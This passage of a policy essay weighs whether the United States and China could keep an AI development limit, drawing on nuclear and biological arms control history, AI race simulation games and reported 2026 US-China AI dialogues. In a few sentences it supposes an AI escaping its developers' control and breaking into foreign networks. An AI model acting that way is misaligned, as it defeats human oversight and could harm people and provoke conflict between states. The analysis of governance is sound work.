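Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. A better order of steps might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. But the episode suggests that a country that is catching up will distrust any limit that takes effect before it has caught up.

China still reasons this way about nuclear weapons. It has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing them because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that China had offered to stop building warheads if the United States gave up 2,000, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*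 (2026). The United States has roughly 3,700 stockpiled warheads and China more than 600, so even after that cut the American arsenal would be nearly three times the size of China's. Trump called deep cuts "a hard thing to do".

The same dispute could arise over AI chips. A freeze at the numbers CSIS projected for the end of 2025 would fix the American advantage at about three to one, while equality would require the United States to switch off two-thirds of its chips. China would find it easier to accept a common ceiling on what AIs can do, since that would give it the enforced tie that Astral Codex Ten expects it to want, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

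Xi Jinping's statement before the November summit is a small sign that China's position on nuclear weapons may be softening. It repeated the call to abolish them but, as the Arms Control Association noticed, left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The omission could reflect a new policy or just a shorter statement.

### Limits that rivals kept for decades

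The START treaty is the best evidence that great powers can keep a limit. The Soviet Union collapsed less than five months after signing it, yet Russia and the United States finished their reductions on time in 2001. The treaty's checks were intrusive, with American inspectors monitoring the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, around the clock until it expired, much as Plan A would put auditors in chip factories.

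New START ended more slowly. The pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but said it would stay within its numerical limits. American officials later concluded that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit and may at times have slightly exceeded it. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no cap for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

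New START's numerical limits outlasted its inspections, probably because a small violation would not have mattered much. If Russia had secretly deployed 10 percent more warheads than the treaty allowed, it would have gained 155, and the United States would still have had about 1,550 with which to retaliate, so each side could tolerate some uncertainty about the other. A secret AI project is more dangerous because it may grow into a decisive lead, so few leaders would keep to an AI limit through nearly six years without an inspection.

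A pandemic and a war in Europe ended the inspections, although nobody had caught Russia in a large violation. A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

### A ban that one side ignored

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids an entire kind of research and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program, using a civilian organization called Biopreparat as cover. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

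In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Some people in the program had believed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American weapons program in 1969.

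The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning against relying on a promise not to do research. It had no inspections, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have worked. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect biodefense and industrial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between reassuring rivals and keeping secrets, and better AI research would be at least as valuable a secret.

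A secret AGI project might be even harder to expose than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. A defector revealed Biopreparat, and a project staffed mostly by AGIs would have few people who could defect. But it would need a large stock of chips, which might be harder to disguise than a biological weapons laboratory, since such a laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory.

### A deal that worked until a new president left it

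The Iran nuclear deal was designed around a response window, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. Negotiators estimated that this was two or three months before the deal. Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium, which lengthened the window to about a year. The deal also capped the number of centrifuges for ten years, which was supposed to keep the window open. Gan's example of an AI pause also begins with a window of about a year, but it closes as the stock of chips grows.

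International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018, arguing that the restrictions expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In early 2023, an American defense official estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about 12 days.

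The Iran nuclear deal had good verification, but a new US president still left it because he considered it a bad bargain. The deal restrained only Iran, so it resembles a bar on a newcomer more than a limit that two AGI powers accept together. A president would have a reason to hesitate before leaving a mutual limit, because leaving would free China as well as the United States. Still, the United States stayed in the Iran deal for only 28 months after it took effect, and left under the first new president.

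Any pause of more than four years would have to survive at least one American presidential election. If, for illustration, each election brought a 20 percent chance that the winner would abandon the agreement, its chance of surviving three elections would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, even if nobody cheated. China's leadership changes less often, but an aging ruler with no obvious successor poses a different kind of risk.

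### What players do in simulated AI races

No government has yet had to decide whether to keep an AI limit, but people have role-played the decision. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Players act as the leaders of governments and technology companies while AI advances over several simulated years. They decide what to develop and how to treat their rivals, and facilitators determine the consequences.

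In the simulation games, racing made the world less stable, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Rivals repeatedly reached agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, presumably because a team that can steal or sabotage its rival's AI has less need to bargain, and a team that fears theft has more reason to hide its work. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game, so a frightening event might make possible a deal that nobody would have considered a round earlier.

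The study relies on facilitators' observations, so it is better evidence of how agreements form and fail than of how often they do. Even if a careful count had shown that about half of 43 independent games ended in cooperation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent.

Real leaders may also not behave like the players. The designers of a game decide how dangerous unsafe AI is, so the finding that cooperation prevents disaster partly reflects their assumptions. People who agree to spend hours in an AI workshop may worry about AI more than the average minister does. They also risk nothing by trusting a rival, have no voters or generals to satisfy, and finish playing before their treaty has to survive a change of president. These differences probably make cooperation look easier than it would be. However, players also lack the years of daily contact between officials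 that Kokotajlo hopes for, which makes cooperation look harder.

In other war games, which David Abecassis described, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. The two sets of games had different rules and players, so they can't establish how likely cooperation is, but in both, teams that had a good way to attack a rival's AI tended to consider doing so.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

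Under President Biden, the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. The most significant result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

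Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's official summary of the summit explicitly mentioned technology (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). On May 19, however, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

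A White House fact sheet on the September summit in Washington, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, and both presidents agreed to use the term. The fact sheet also announced a direct channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

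The United States and China have not yet defined what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

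The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on November 10. He expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command. Shared test methods could be useful later, because inspectors checking compliance with a limit would need an agreed way to measure what an AI can do.

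The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Two understandings on AI came out of it, and the accounts of both come from interviews with American leaders afterward. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that a person should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

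None of these reported terms limits AI development or prevents other countries from building AGI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also says that the dialogue covers testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down.

### How much the new terms could do

The military understanding goes further than the Biden-Xi agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would not prevent the attack that Seth Herd fears most, in which a leader orders an obedient AGI to disable a rival's weapons. That order would comply with the understanding because a person made the decision. Compliance is also hard to check, since a foreign inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

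The incident channel could help with accidents. If an American AI escaped its developers' control and broke into Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep China from treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government. The channel would help less with cheating, because a government is unlikely to report its own secret project. Still, officials who already know each other might spend less of the response window arguing about a suspected violation, provided the channel is staffed with people who understand AI, not only diplomats who pass on messages.

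Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear forces nine years later. Small steps can therefore come before large ones, although nobody can say how much the hotline contributed to the treaties. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, recommends that governments cooperate early on concrete matters with low stakes, so that they have precedents and working relationships when the stakes rise. George Chen, a consultant who attended a business meeting in Shenzhen, made a similar case for starting with farm trade (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

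If AI progress left only a few years before AGI, a sequence that took nine years in the Cold War would finish too late. Low-stakes cooperation also tends to stop when relations get worse, which is when governments need it most. China dropped its nuclear arms control talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States broke off strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

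Summit declarations are an even weaker guide to conduct. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met as a group in Shenzhen and affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their governments had endorsed the same sentence on January 3, 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint at using nuclear weapons, as Croucher points out. The new declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date or agenda, and Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

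### Competing while they talk

US officials showed little interest in a limit during the same months. Trump said in September that new guardrails were unappealing because the United States might lose its lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the summit, Trump supported minimum guardrails but promised not to allow strong regulation that would hold the technology back.

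The timing of the chip restrictions does not prove bad faith. A government can want a warning system for accidents and still want to win, just as the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they installed the hotline. Washington could even offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, but China may not value that offer for long. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own. As China makes more chips at home, the United States will have less leverage over a deal, and inspectors would have more factories to watch.

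China's conduct is harder to interpret. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control, which commits China to nothing specific. In its official statements of 2026, China favors dialogue and better governance but doesn't offer to limit its models or let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps explained the summit's modest results. Both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have declared AI essential to global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. In terms of Gan's game, they agree that some outcomes would be terrible but have not agreed that racing makes those outcomes much more likely.

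The next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time that year. Trade will compete for their attention, because their tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027. A wider AI agreement among the G20 countries is unlikely, since the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. A deal that rests on these meetings would also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, before most proposed pauses would end.

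### Signs that motives are changing

Governments might accept more limits if their leaders saw the danger differently. In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

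Qiushi matters because party officials read it to learn which ideas are acceptable. The essay makes it safer for them to discuss the loss of control over AI, and it weakens the American argument that China does not take the danger seriously. But the essay is not policy, and China has an interest in warning about AI while it is behind, since a slowdown would mostly hold back the leader. A more convincing sign would be a restriction on a leading Chinese company that set China back in the AI race.

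American companies have given a signal of that costlier kind. In September 2026, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also holding back some of its development. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security. Companies that slow down on their own can lose customers and investors to those that don't, so they have a commercial reason to want a limit that binds everyone. But they might stop supporting a limit if it protected their rivals' position.

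American voters are uneasy too. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. A president who slowed AI development would therefore have a receptive audience, but these polls don't show that voters would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centers. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may also care more about jobs than about superintelligence.

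The nuclear freeze movement shows how indirectly such opinion can work. In 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race, and polls found that over 70 percent of Americans wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. President Reagan opposed a freeze and won reelection in 1984 by a landslide. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed, and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was at least as important. Public support did not make Reagan want an agreement, but it probably made one easier to defend once he decided to pursue it.

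A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator voted. New START passed with 71 in 2010. Democrats would have to supply many of those votes for a treaty that Trump negotiated, but their Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the three-way summit in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal, according to The Korea Times. A president could avoid the vote by making a political agreement, as President Obama did with Iran, but the next president could leave it without asking anyone. Ratification doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last either. President George W. Bush withdrew from the missile defense treaty that the Senate had approved 30 years earlier.
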